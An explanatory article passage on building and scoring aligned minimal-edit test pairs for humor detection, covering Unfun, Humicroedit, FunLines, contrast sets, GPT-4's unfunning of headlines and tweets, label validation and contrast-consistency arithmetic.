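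The rejection rate was low, but the workers evidently left traces of their editing in the revised reviews. A BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained to tell original reviews from revised ones was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers list eight common tricks, including putting scare quotes around praise, turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", and changing a rating of 3 stars to 8. A classifier could in principle learn to recognize these traces instead of the sentiment.

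Two workers editing the same review usually changed different parts of it. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the word positions that either one changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest reviews. A long review has many places to insert a complaint, so it has no single minimal edit. Headlines and one-line jokes presumably leave editors less choice.

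Gardner and colleagues prefer to have a dataset's own makers write the edits, rather than crowd workers, because the makers know best what the dataset should test and would have trouble explaining that to others. In one negative film review, the writer had been "extremely tolerant" and had felt "quite sick" by the end. The researchers changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", and kept everything else, including a remark that the film got a bad review in the newspaper. A classifier can't label the edited review correctly just by counting negative words. A less successful edit, in another review, changed "It is rich" to "It is low budgeted", which is awkward English and not clearly a criticism.

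They also advise editors not to look at a model's answers while editing, since the edits would drift towards that model's particular weaknesses. In 2020 they doubted that a program could write edits that change the label, because in most cases the program would already have to be able to do the task.

### Making serious headlines funny

An aligned pair can also start from the serious text. Hossain, Krumm and Gamon (2019), in *President Vows to Cut Taxes Hair*, collected real headlines posted on Reddit and paid crowd workers to make them funny by replacing one noun, verb or name with a single word. They called the result Humicroedit. In "Kushner to visit Mexico following latest Trump tirades", for example, a worker replaced "Mexico" with "therapist". Five judges graded each edit from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny), and this one averaged 2.8.

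Few edits were that good, even though the researchers had accepted only 57.5% of the candidate editors and banned profanity and toilet humor. The 15,095 edits averaged 0.94, just below "slightly funny". Over time the editors began reusing the same tricks and a small set of words, so the judges kept seeing identical jokes and stopped finding them funny. The researchers had to bring in new editors and drop some of the old ones. Common insertions included "hair", "pants", "clown" and "sandwich", and a detector could learn a list like that without learning what makes the jokes funny.

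In 2020 Hossain, Krumm and colleagues turned the same task into a competition with cash prizes, described in *Stimulating Creativity with FunLines*. The competition attracted 290 players on a budget of $1,000. Players could skip headlines they didn't like and see how others rated their edits. The average rating rose to 1.26, and 53.4% of the inserted words were unique, against 41.2% in Humicroedit. The averages are not strictly comparable because the two rating scales have different labels. But a 3 meant "very funny" in FunLines and only "funny" in Humicroedit, which if anything should have lowered the FunLines ratings.

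FunLines breaks Gardner and colleagues' rule about models. As soon as a player submitted an edit, a BERT model trained on earlier ratings estimated how funny it was. The estimates helped players improve, but they may also have taught players what the model rates as funny.

| Editors | Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfun.me players | Make satirical headlines serious | | Points and badges |
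| Crowd workers (Kaushik and colleagues) | Reverse the sentiment of film reviews | About 5 minutes per review | 65 cents per revision |
| Experts (Gardner and colleagues) | Change the correct label of test items | 1–3 minutes per item for most datasets, 10–15 for sentence parsing | Researchers' own time |
| Crowd workers (Humicroedit) | Make news headlines funny | | 10 cents per edit, 29.8 cents with ratings and screening |
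| FunLines players | Make news headlines funny | About 25 seconds per edit | 12.1 cents per headline with ratings |

Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778, a total that also covered a second set of edits, made to sentence pairs from SNLI. Three of the experts needed about 70 hours to write and check edits of 588 film reviews. That is roughly seven minutes per review, longer than the average for most datasets.

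Humicroedit and FunLines pair real serious headlines with amateur jokes, many of which aren't funny. Unfun has professional jokes, but amateurs wrote the serious versions and sometimes left the humor in. Unfun's flaw seems easier to fix, because raters can identify the failed edits and the researcher can drop them, whereas good jokes are scarce. *The Onion* accepts only about 16 of the 600 headlines its writers propose each week.

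### Language models play the game

Horvitz and colleagues gave the Unfun task to the language models GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. The game had produced 11,831 pairs by February 2023. The researchers selected 867 of these in which players had found the original funny and the edited version not funny. They set aside a tenth of the selected pairs as examples for the prompts and used the rest for development and testing. After they removed repeated headlines, the test set had 375 pairs, and 3,882 pairs from the remaining data were available for training.

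The prompt for each headline contained eight randomly chosen example pairs and a one-sentence instruction, which called for an assistant that edits humorous headlines "to make them realistic". The instruction didn't mention keeping the edits small, so the models had to infer that from the examples. When the same researchers later had GPT-4 edit tweets in Hindi and English, they told it to keep the punctuation as close to the original as possible, a sensible precaution because the Portuguese detector relied heavily on full stops.

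They also built a much simpler editor called RoBERTa-swap. It uses the fact that RoBERTa can predict a hidden word from the words around it, and it works as follows:

1. Hide one token of the headline (a word or part of a word) and have RoBERTa predict it from the rest. Do this for every token in turn.
2. At each position, divide the probability of RoBERTa's top prediction by the probability of the token that was really there.
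3. Find the position where this ratio is largest, and put RoBERTa's prediction there.
4. Repeat the procedure on the new headline until it has made three swaps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that RoBERTa assigns "Delicious" in the species headline a probability of 0.0001 and its top prediction, "Two", a probability of 0.1. The ratio is 1,000. If the top prediction for the position of "New" is only twice as likely as "New", the ratio there is 2. The program would therefore replace "Delicious" first, producing "Scientists Discover Two New Species". The idea comes from the incongruity theory of humor, which links humor to surprise, so the most surprising word is a good candidate for the joke. But the program can't distinguish a funny word from one that is merely rare, and it makes two more swaps even if the first removed the humor.

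Horvitz and colleagues evaluated the edits in two ways. Ten American university students judged whether headlines were real news, satire or neither, and how funny the satirical ones were. Three students judged each of the 100 headlines from each source, and the majority decided. The researchers also trained humor classifiers, each on *Onion* headlines and non-humorous headlines from a single source, and tested them all on the same 375 pairs of *Onion* headlines and players' edits. Giving every text the same label would score 50% on this test.

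| Source of the non-humorous headlines | Average edit distance | Judged real | Judged at least slightly funny | Coherent | Mistral classifier accuracy | RoBERTa classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfun players | 2.9 | 33% | 21% | 92% | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 49% | 21% | 99% | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 51% | 23% | 98% | 72.9% | 65.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.4 | 21% | 50% | 96% | 70.9% | 64.7% |
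| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | – | – | – | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| RoBERTa-swap | 2.7 | 30% | 15% | 86% | 69.9% | 62.7% |
| Unrelated real news | – | 81% | 2% | 93% | 66.3% | 64.1% |

The students took GPT-4's edits for real news significantly more often than the players' edits, and found them funny equally often. Horvitz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can outperform people at removing humor. The comparison slightly favors the models, though, because players lost points for every extra word they changed. GPT-4 changed about one word more per headline, which may explain some of its advantage. A fifth of GPT-4's edits were still at least slightly funny.

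Mistral-7B-Instruct, by contrast, changed fewer words than the players but left half the headlines at least slightly funny. RoBERTa-swap did surprisingly well for a crude method. Its edits passed for real headlines about as often as the players' did, although more of them were incoherent.

In the classifier test, the players' edits were the best training data and GPT-4's were second, 3.8 points behind with Mistral and 2.8 with RoBERTa. The gap may overstate the difference in quality, because the test edits also came from players and a classifier trained on players' edits could benefit from patterns specific to their edits. The comparison with unrelated news is probably more informative. With Mistral, training on GPT-4's edits gave an accuracy ten points higher than training on real news, and even the worst edits were better training data than real news. With RoBERTa, however, real news was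 better than the edits from Mistral-7B or RoBERTa-swap. Pairing each joke with a near copy doesn't help much if many of the copies are still jokes or no longer make sense.

The models could also have memorized the players' edits, which were available online. Horvitz and colleagues checked 200 edits from each model, and GPT-4 had the most that matched a player's, with 7. Most of the matches were simple edits that a model could easily have found on its own.

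### One headline, three editors

Averages don't show how individual edits succeed or fail. One of the *Onion* headlines in the study is "Obama takes surprise caller during weekly radio address". The joke is that nobody could phone in, because the president's weekly address was a short recorded speech. An editor has to remove this contradiction to make the headline serious.

The human player deleted "surprise", the smallest possible edit. This makes the headline sound a little more routine, although Obama still takes a call in the middle of a speech. Readers who don't know what the weekly address was might believe it, but anyone who does know will still see the joke.

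GPT-4 replaced "surprise" with "unexpected". The two words mean the same thing here, so the joke is intact. If a test set labeled the edited text as not humorous, a detector would be marked wrong for correctly answering "humorous".

GPT-3.5 kept "surprise" and changed "weekly radio address" to "live radio interview". The headline is now believable because people phone in to live interviews, sometimes unexpectedly. This is the best of the three edits, although it is the largest, with a distance of 2. It would probably score well under Unfun's rule too, despite its lower similarity of 0.75, against 0.875 for each of the other two. If raters were 90% sure that this headline was real and 40% sure about GPT-4's, it would earn about 820 points and GPT-4's about 590.

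RoBERTa-swap produced "Panama takes in migrants during weekly radio address". It replaced three words but kept "weekly radio address", which GPT-3.5 had rightly changed. The phrase is ordinary, so a program that looks for improbable words is unlikely to replace it. The humor comes from combining the address with a caller, and neither is surprising alone.

### Why removing humor was easier than writing it

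Horvitz and colleagues also reversed the task by giving the models players' serious headlines and asking for humorous ones. The students found 45% of GPT-4's attempts at least slightly funny and 10% funny, compared with 68% and 24% for *The Onion*. GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4. The models' jokes also made poor training data. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's satire and players' serious headlines scored 69.5% with Mistral and 59.7% with RoBERTa, more than ten points below those trained on real *Onion* headlines. Training on edits from RoBERTa-swap, which only removes humor, worked as well or better.

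The researchers suggest that this is because of how language models work. Models are trained to assign high probability to the words people wrote, so they tend to choose probable words when they write. This suits them to replacing an odd word with a reasonable one. A joke needs an unlikely word that still fits, such as "God" in the bipolar disorder headline, and choosing likely words is a poor way to find one. The results for RoBERTa-swap support this explanation, since it had no instructions or example pairs and could only swap improbable words for probable ones. They also weaken Gardner and colleagues' argument that a program must be able to do a task before it can write edits for that task.

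But part of the difference comes from the task rather than from language models. West and Horvitz point out that the editor only has to undo creative work that somebody else has already done. Many small edits can make a funny headline serious, while few, if any, can make most serious headlines funny. People also find removing humor easier than adding it, which is why West and Horvitz had players remove it.

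### Later evidence

Later work supports the finding that models are good at removing humor. In 2025, Turgeman and colleagues reviewed 3,000 dad jokes that GPT-4 Turbo had edited to be unfunny and found no surviving punchlines. Only 2.63% of the edits had lost the style or content of the original, typically because the model had summarized the joke. These results look much better than GPT-4's on satirical headlines, but Turgeman and colleagues checked for a punchline, whereas Horvitz and colleagues asked students whether the headline was funny. Many dad jokes also depend on a single pun, which is easier to find and remove than the conflict in a satirical headline.

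Removing a pun does not always remove the humor. *Pun Unintended* (2025) uses a prompt that asks a model for pairs of puns and matching non-puns, with examples such as "This vacuum always sucks!" and "This vacuum always disappoints!" The prompt defines non-puns as jokes or statements without that kind of wordplay, so a non-pun can still be funny. "Old squirrels never die, they just go crazy!" has "crazy" in place of "nuts", which removes the pun, but it still sounds like a joke. Such pairs suit a test of pun detection but would be risky in a test of humor detection.

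The claim that models write humor badly has held up less well. In *CleanComedy* (2024), English jokes by GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, received the highest humor score, slightly above a sample of 100 human-written jokes. The human jokes came from a dataset that the researchers had filtered to remove offensive material. They suspect that such filtering makes jokes duller, so the human jokes may have been easier to beat.

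By 2026, SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, included a contest for writing jokes. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry that plans, writes, criticizes and selects jokes in separate steps. Its designers also let four leading models call tools freely, including a program that checked whether the jokes met the task's constraints, but did not judge the resulting English jokes to be any better. This suggests that more elaborate methods don't necessarily help. It shows little about how the jokes compare with human ones, since it only compares two ways of running the models. Another entry, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), treats the problem as predicting what an audience will prefer.

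Progress is hard to measure because people disagree about which jokes are better. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines and agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. If agreement means that all three chose the same joke, this is not far above the 25% expected by chance. However, another measure in the paper, which includes a language model's verdicts, indicates moderate agreement. The language model used as a judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, so rankings that rely on such a judge are weak evidence that a model has become funny.

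None of these later studies had one model both remove and add humor and then asked the same people to rate the results, as Horvitz and colleagues did. The gap Horvitz and colleagues measured has therefore been shown only for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It has probably narrowed since, because models had far more room to improve at writing jokes than at removing them.

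## Checking that an edited text is a fair test item

An edit that leaves the joke in place or turns the text into nonsense makes a bad test item, so researchers need to check each edited text before using it. The checks cover whether the humor is gone, whether the text makes sense, how much of it changed, whether it still looks like the same kind of text as the original, and whether the editor copied an answer that was already public.

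### Is the humor gone?

Horvitz and colleagues had three bilingual annotators rate the Hindi-English tweets and used the majority rating for each. They also used GPT-4 to check its own edits. They gave it some labelled examples, had it classify each edit as humorous or not, and dropped those it classified as humorous, which left only 56 of 125.

| Tweets | Number | Judged humorous | Judged coherent | Average edit distance |
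|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled humorous | 125 | 48.0% | 93.6% | – |
| Labelled non-humorous | 125 | 16.8% | 92.8% | – |
| GPT-4's edits of humorous tweets | 125 | 16.0% | 93.6% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4's edits that passed its own filter | 56 | 3.6% | 89.3% | 6.9 |

The annotators found 20 of GPT-4's edits humorous, but they also found 21 of the tweets already labeled "non-humorous" humorous. Some of the 16% therefore probably comes from differences in taste, not from failed edits. The 3.6% is only two tweets out of 56, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 12%.

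It is more worrying that the annotators found only 48% of the supposedly humorous tweets humorous. Horvitz and colleagues attribute this to differences in background knowledge and context. The instructions also count insults as humorous, which may have contributed. If a tweet isn't funny, an editor can't remove its humor, and the pair doesn't test what it should. If all the edits that were still funny came from tweets that the annotators would have found funny, about a third of the funny tweets (16 in 48) kept their humor. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, given how many ordinary tweets the annotators also found funny, but it is a good reason to have people rate both halves of a pair. For their *Onion* pairs, the researchers required a funniness rating above 0.8 for the original and below 0.2 for the edit, although a single rating was enough.

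One *Onion* headline in the study is "Tom Petty to play some new stuff he's been working on at Super Bowl". The joke is presumably that the audience wants to hear the hits. GPT-4 changed it to "Tom Petty to perform new material at Super Bowl", which fails this check because it is the same joke in drier words. GPT-3.5 removed the joke by having him "perform classic hits".

### How much the annotators agreed

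Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is defined as

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of ratings of the same text that differ. D_e is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if someone shuffled the ratings among all the texts. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the tweets, alpha was 0.377 for humor and 0.206 for coherence.

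Coherence can have a lower alpha than humor even if the annotators disagreed about it less often, because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly all tweets get the same label. Suppose annotators call 30% of tweets humorous and 90% coherent. Ratings paired at random would differ 42% of the time for humor (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 18% of the time for coherence. Alphas of 0.377 for humor and 0.206 for coherence would then mean that two annotators actually differ on about 26% of tweets for humor and 14% for coherence.

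Low agreement about humor is normal. When students rated headlines, alpha was 0.333 for whether a headline was at least slightly funny. In *HumorGen*, alpha was about 0.41 for comparisons of jokes, with a language model among the raters. The students agreed more on whether a headline was real news (0.507), so that may be the more reliable question to ask about satire.

A majority vote hides some of this disagreement. An edited text can be labeled "not humorous" in the test even though one annotator in three thought it was funny. Requiring a unanimous vote would make the labels more reliable but leave fewer test items.

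### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share q of the edits are still funny and the test labels all of them "not humorous". A perfect detector will get exactly those wrong and score 1 − q. If q is 16%, it scores 84% on the edits, and 92% on a test with equal numbers of edits and correctly labelled jokes. (Gardner and colleagues estimated such ceilings more directly, by having people label the contrast sets.)

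Wrong labels can't explain why the detector in the tweet experiment scored only 18.6% on the edits, far below this ceiling. Even if 16% of the labels were wrong and the detector had been marked wrong on all of those tweets, it would have been right on only 22% of the rest (0.186/0.84). The real correction should be smaller, because the annotators had also vetted these edits.

Wrong labels on the revised texts could easily explain a small drop in accuracy. A BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 1,707 film reviews was 87.4% accurate on original reviews and 82.2% accurate on revised ones. If its true accuracy were 87.4% on both, wrong labels on 7% of the revised reviews would produce the whole gap. Probably fewer were mislabeled, since the researchers had read every revision. For the SNLI sentence pairs, they had three new workers check each label, settled any split votes themselves,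 and discarded about 9% of the data.

Model-written edits can be much worse if nobody checks them. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) hand-labelled a sample of their GPT-3 edits and found that 41% of the film review edits and 40% of the sentence-pair edits had the wrong label. The edits were meant for training, where they improved results on several other datasets despite the errors. In a test with the same error rates, a perfect classifier would score only about 59% on film reviews and 60% on sentence pairs.

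The same arithmetic casts doubt on the ordinary tweets. The new annotators agreed with the existing label on 48.0% of the humorous tweets and 83.2% of the non-humorous ones. Humorous tweets make up 61% of the dataset, so the annotators would score about 62% overall, compared with 69.5% for the trained detector. A program that matches the labels better than people do has probably learned something other than humor, such as the first annotators' habits or surface cues in the tweets.

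### Is the text coherent?

Eight of GPT-4's 125 edits failed the coherence check, and six of those eight were among the 56 that passed its humor filter. Garbled text is often not funny, so a humor filter can't replace a coherence check.

Both people and language models write incoherent edits. In another *Onion* headline, a football team's offensive line doubts it can open a "big enough hole" for a player. An Unfun player changed this to "stable positioning hole", which means nothing. In an example from Dixit and colleagues, GPT-3 turned a scathing film review into a positive one. Most of the new review is clearly positive, but its closing advice to "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture" makes no sense.

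Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, studied model-written edits in six languages, including Hindi, that were meant to change a classifier's prediction. They found four recurring kinds of error: copy-paste, negation, inconsistency and language confusion. Copy-paste was the most prominent. To check fluency automatically, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

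exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 40 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a poor check for unfunned texts because jokes often depend on an unlikely word, so removing the joke tends to lower the perplexity even if the edit is clumsy. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. On one dataset, edits by the same model averaged 46.3 in English and 4.8 in Hindi. Wang and colleagues take the low Hindi figures as a sign of better fluency, but the scoring model may have split Hindi words into smaller, more predictable pieces.

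### Is the edit small?

GPT-4 changed an average of 6.6 words per tweet, compared with 3.8 per headline. Tweets may be longer than headlines, so the edits weren't necessarily larger in proportion, but some were certainly too large. For example, GPT-4 turned a tweet comparing husbands to a bar of Vim dish soap into a statement that husbands should be dedicated and supportive for a long time. The two versions share only the Hindi word for "and", and its position differs so much that the edit distance is still 11, the full length of the original. Under the rules of Unfun.me, the similarity would be zero, so the edit would earn no reward. GPT-4 did better with a tweet that recommended keeping a pigeon instead of using Vodafone. It replaced the pigeon with another network provider, which removed the joke and kept the complaint.

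An editor told to change as little as possible may change too little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven language models predict things like whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, then change the facts to flip their own predictions. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to describe a house above that price, it chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On an income-prediction task, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. These figures don't apply to jokes, because the models were editing a few numbers and categories to flip their own predictions, but an editor who tries to keep as many words as possible could easily leave the joke in.

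Another approach, used in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), is to have a language model keep revising a text, with feedback after each attempt, until a classifier's label changes. When Qwen3-32B edited news articles, a single request for a minimal edit changed the label 16% of the time, and repeated attempts with several kinds of feedback raised this to 97.5%. But the similarity in meaning between the edited and original texts fell from 0.86 to 0.47, where 1 is the maximum. A test written with this method should also keep the detector being tested out of the loop, because otherwise the process will favor edits that the detector already gets right.

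### Does it look like the original kind of text?

The Vim edit is also faulty because it is entirely in Hindi, while the original begins in English. Another of GPT-4's edits replaces a hashtag with ordinary words. If such changes were common, a classifier could use them to identify the edited tweets.

A BERT model distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, presumably by relying on traces of this kind. Naive Bayes scored 69.2%, so word frequencies alone are enough to identify many of the revisions. On the sentence pairs, BERT scored 64.8% or 69.7%, depending on which sentence the workers had revised, while always giving the more common answer would score 66.7%. Short texts may leave less room for an editor's habits to show, which would make edited tweets and headlines fairer test items.

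These traces are a bigger problem for humor than for film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues' workers made positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, so knowing that a review had been edited didn't reveal its sentiment. Unfunning only removes humor, so all the edited texts are supposed to be non-humorous, and a classifier that recognized edits 77.3% of the time would look like a humor detector with the same accuracy.

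The risk is greatest for a detector trained on edits by the same editor. A detector trained only on ordinary tweets can't have learned to associate GPT-4's style with the label "not humorous", although unfamiliar wording could still confuse it. Horvitz and colleagues don't report testing whether a classifier can recognize GPT-4's edits. To control for style, GPT-4 could also reword some jokes without removing the humor, as it did by accident with the Tom Petty headline, so that both labels include text in its style. If a detector did badly on the reworded jokes too, the wording would be at least part of the cause.

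### Did the editor copy a known answer?

Horvitz and colleagues compared 200 *Onion* edits from each editor with the players' published edits. They found 7 matches for GPT-4, 3 for GPT-3.5, 2 for each version of Mistral-7B and none for RoBERTa-swap. One match came from "Egypt plunges into state of Middle East", where the obvious edit is to replace "Middle East" with "crisis".

The check for verbatim copying would miss an edit that a model had memorized and slightly reworded. But verbatim copying, at 7 in 200 (3.5%), can't account for much of GPT-4's performance, and for the tweets, no edited versions existed for GPT-4 to copy. Copying also matters more for judging the editor than for judging the test item, because a good human edit is still a good test item if GPT-4 repeats it. A test is at greater risk if the model being tested was trained on both the original text and its edit.

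### Letting a model do the checking

GPT-4's filter discarded 69 of its 125 edits. By the annotators' ratings, these included 18 of the 20 bad edits, which were still humorous, but also 51 of the 105 good ones. The 51 may well include the doubtful cases, in which something still sounds like a joke, and these are probably the hardest for a detector. A test built from the other 56 edits would have cleaner labels, but it might be easier.

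Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this effect in grammar tests. Each item is a pair of similar sentences, one of which is supposed to be more acceptable. In an English set of 348 pairs, the human judges did not support the intended answer for 19. Three recent language models chose the better sentence in each pair and agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a checker that approved every pair would also be right about 95% of the time, and the models caught only 9% to 20% of the intended answers that people rejected, while a single person caught 47%.

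The models' false alarms weren't random either. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the English pairs and a larger set in Quebec French. Among pairs that people accepted, the smaller models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on the rest. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on humor.

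This bias apparently does not affect the edits in the final tweet test. The test has 97 edits, exactly the number left if you remove the 20 humorous and 8 incoherent ones from the 125. This suggests that the annotators selected them without GPT-4's filter, which Horvitz and colleagues did use for the training data.

A different model might judge edited texts better than the model that edited them. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' verdicts on edited texts with those of 90 people. Models from a different family than the editor, with no fine-tuning on the dataset, tended to come closest to the human verdicts. Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78% on how many edits had succeeded. The edits did need checking, because people judged only 42% to 73% of the sentiment edits successful, depending on the editor and method.

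Humor may be harder to judge than sentiment. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compares human and model ratings of answers in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game where players improvise funny replies to a prompt. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.22 to 0.44, and the models gave high ratings to irrelevant answers that people didn't find funny. But people and models agreed surprisingly well on deliberately serious answers, which are closer to unfunned texts. A model might therefore be better at confirming that a text is serious than at rating jokes.

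Tang and Qu recommend sending the items that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. For the tweets, judges would have taken a second look at 69 edits, most of which would have been worth keeping.

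## Scoring a model on edited pairs

Accuracy, the share of texts the detector labels correctly, doesn't depend on which edit belongs to which joke. Gardner and colleagues therefore also score each text and its edits as a unit.

### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

The definition starts with one item x from an ordinary test set, which Gardner and colleagues call the pivot. A distance d(x, x′) measures how much another text x′ differs from the pivot, and a threshold ε sets how much difference to allow. If y′ is the correct label of x′, the local decision boundary around x is

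{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

The local decision boundary is the set of all texts closer to the pivot than ε, each with its correct label. A boundary is normally a line or surface that separates the labels, which is hard to picture when the inputs are headlines. The set of labelled texts gives the same information and works for any kind of input.

If the species headline is the pivot, distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements, and ε is 2, then the set contains the headline and every text one word edit away from it. It includes "Scientists Discover New Species", labeled "not humorous", and "Researchers Discover Delicious New Species", labeled "humorous". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the set has about 550,000 texts, most of them nonsense.

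A contrast set C(x) is a sample of texts from the local decision boundary around a pivot x, since nobody could label every text there. The correct label of a sampled text usually differs from the pivot's. Gardner and colleagues let experts judge which texts were similar enough to the pivot instead of computing distances.

If ŷ′ is the model's label for x′, the model is consistent on a contrast set when

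ŷ′ = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model labels every text correctly. The published figures include the pivot (the original text) in its set, so with one edit per joke, the detector must label both the joke and its edited version correctly. Adding more edits to the sets can't raise the score, so the score is an upper bound on what the detector would get if more edits were tested. Even when the detector passes a set, half a million neighbouring texts remain untested.

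*SCORE* (2025) uses "consistency" differently. Its consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that agree, whether or not they are right. A detector that calls both texts in an aligned pair humorous would get a perfect score on this measure, although contrast consistency is meant to fail such a detector.

### A hundred pairs and three detectors

Suppose we test three detectors on 100 aligned pairs. The first labels every text "humorous", the second picks either label with equal probability for each text, and the third correctly labels 90 of the jokes and 20 of the edits.

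| Detector | Jokes right | Edits right | Overall accuracy | Possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "humorous" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | About 50 | About 50 | About 50% | 0–50%, on average 25% |
| Third detector | 90 | 20 | 55% | 10–20% |

The third detector's consistency isn't fixed by its accuracy, because it depends on which jokes and which edits it gets right. Let c be the share of pairs with both texts right and r the share with both wrong. In every other pair the detector gives both texts the same label, so it gets exactly one right. The accuracies on jokes and edits, a and b, must then add up to 2c + (1 − c − r), which gives

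c = a + b − 1 + r

For the third detector, c is 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 + r, or 10% plus r. It got only 10 jokes wrong, so r is at most 10% and c at most 20%. In each pair counted in r, the detector labelled the joke "not humorous" and the serious version "humorous". A detector that reacts to the joke at all should rarely do this, so c is probably close to 10%.

The coin toss has the higher consistency. It gives the two texts different labels half the time, and half of those pairs are labeled correctly. Reports should therefore give the chance level alongside a consistency score. Chance is 25% for pairs and about 3% for sets of five texts with two possible labels. Larger sets also lower the consistency of good models. A model that labels 90% of texts correctly, with errors scattered at random, would be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five.

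### Why the original jokes have to stay in the test

The edited jokes are the hard part of the test, but a detector can score 100% on them alone by always answering "not humorous", since that is the correct label for every one.

This can happen to varying degrees. A classifier typically estimates a probability of humor and labels a text "humorous" if the probability is above 0.5. If someone raises the threshold to 0.99, the detector will label more texts "not humorous", and its score on the edited jokes can only stay the same or rise, although it has learned nothing. Any new errors will be on the unedited jokes, so a score on the edited jokes means little without the accuracy on the unedited ones. F1 doesn't solve the problem, because recall is undefined on a test set with no humorous texts.

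Accuracy on ordinary negatives is also worth reporting. If the third detector also labels most everyday tweets humorous, it overuses the label. If it gets 85% of them right but only 20% of the edits, its errors on the edits come from features they share with jokes.

Film reviews avoid the one-label problem because editors turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Editors could in principle do the same for humor by also adding jokes to serious texts, but good jokes are much harder to write.

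### Labelling one text or choosing between two

Another way to use an aligned pair is to show the model both texts and ask which is funnier. Researchers have tried both this format and separate labeling on the Unfun headlines. Choosing is easier because the model only has to rank the joke above the edit. If a detector gives a joke a 0.95 probability of being humorous and the edited version 0.85, it chooses correctly, but it fails the pair under separate labeling because it labels both texts "humorous".

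The results can differ widely. If the third detector always gives the joke a slightly higher probability than its edit, it chooses correctly in all 100 pairs, but its consistency is only 10%. Guessing also scores higher on the choice (50%) than on consistency (25%).

Asking a model to pick the joke from each pair can show that it is sensitive to the edit even when it gives both texts the same label. But this format also supplies the information that exactly one of the texts is a joke, which a program that filters tweets never gets, so a high score on choices can't replace a score on single texts. It also helps to show a prompted language model each pair in both orders, in case it favors whichever text comes first.

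### What the 2020 study found

Gardner and colleagues tested a strong model of the time on each of their ten datasets, using both the original items and the experts' edits. Most of these models were fine-tuned versions of pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and one edit of each. Nobody answered items they had edited.

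| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
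| DROP: count, sort and calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

(The scores are percentages, but the measures differ. IMDb and PERSPECTRUM use accuracy, for example, while DROP and Quoref use F1. The drops are easier to compare than the levels.)

The human scores help check whether models do worse on the edited items only because those items are harder or badly labelled. They are good evidence against this for film reviews, where people lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 9.6. The evidence is weaker for Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model, so some of the model's drop may come from the items themselves. Gardner and colleagues give no consistency figures for people, which would have been the natural comparison.

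The film reviews have one edit per set and two labels, so the formula for c applies. Without any reversed pairs, consistency would be 93.8 + 84.2 − 100, or 78.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%, and the mismatch could come from rounding or from scoring the original reviews on a slightly different set. Either way, BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly all the pairs it failed, it gave both versions the same label, as a detector does when it calls both a joke and its edit humorous.

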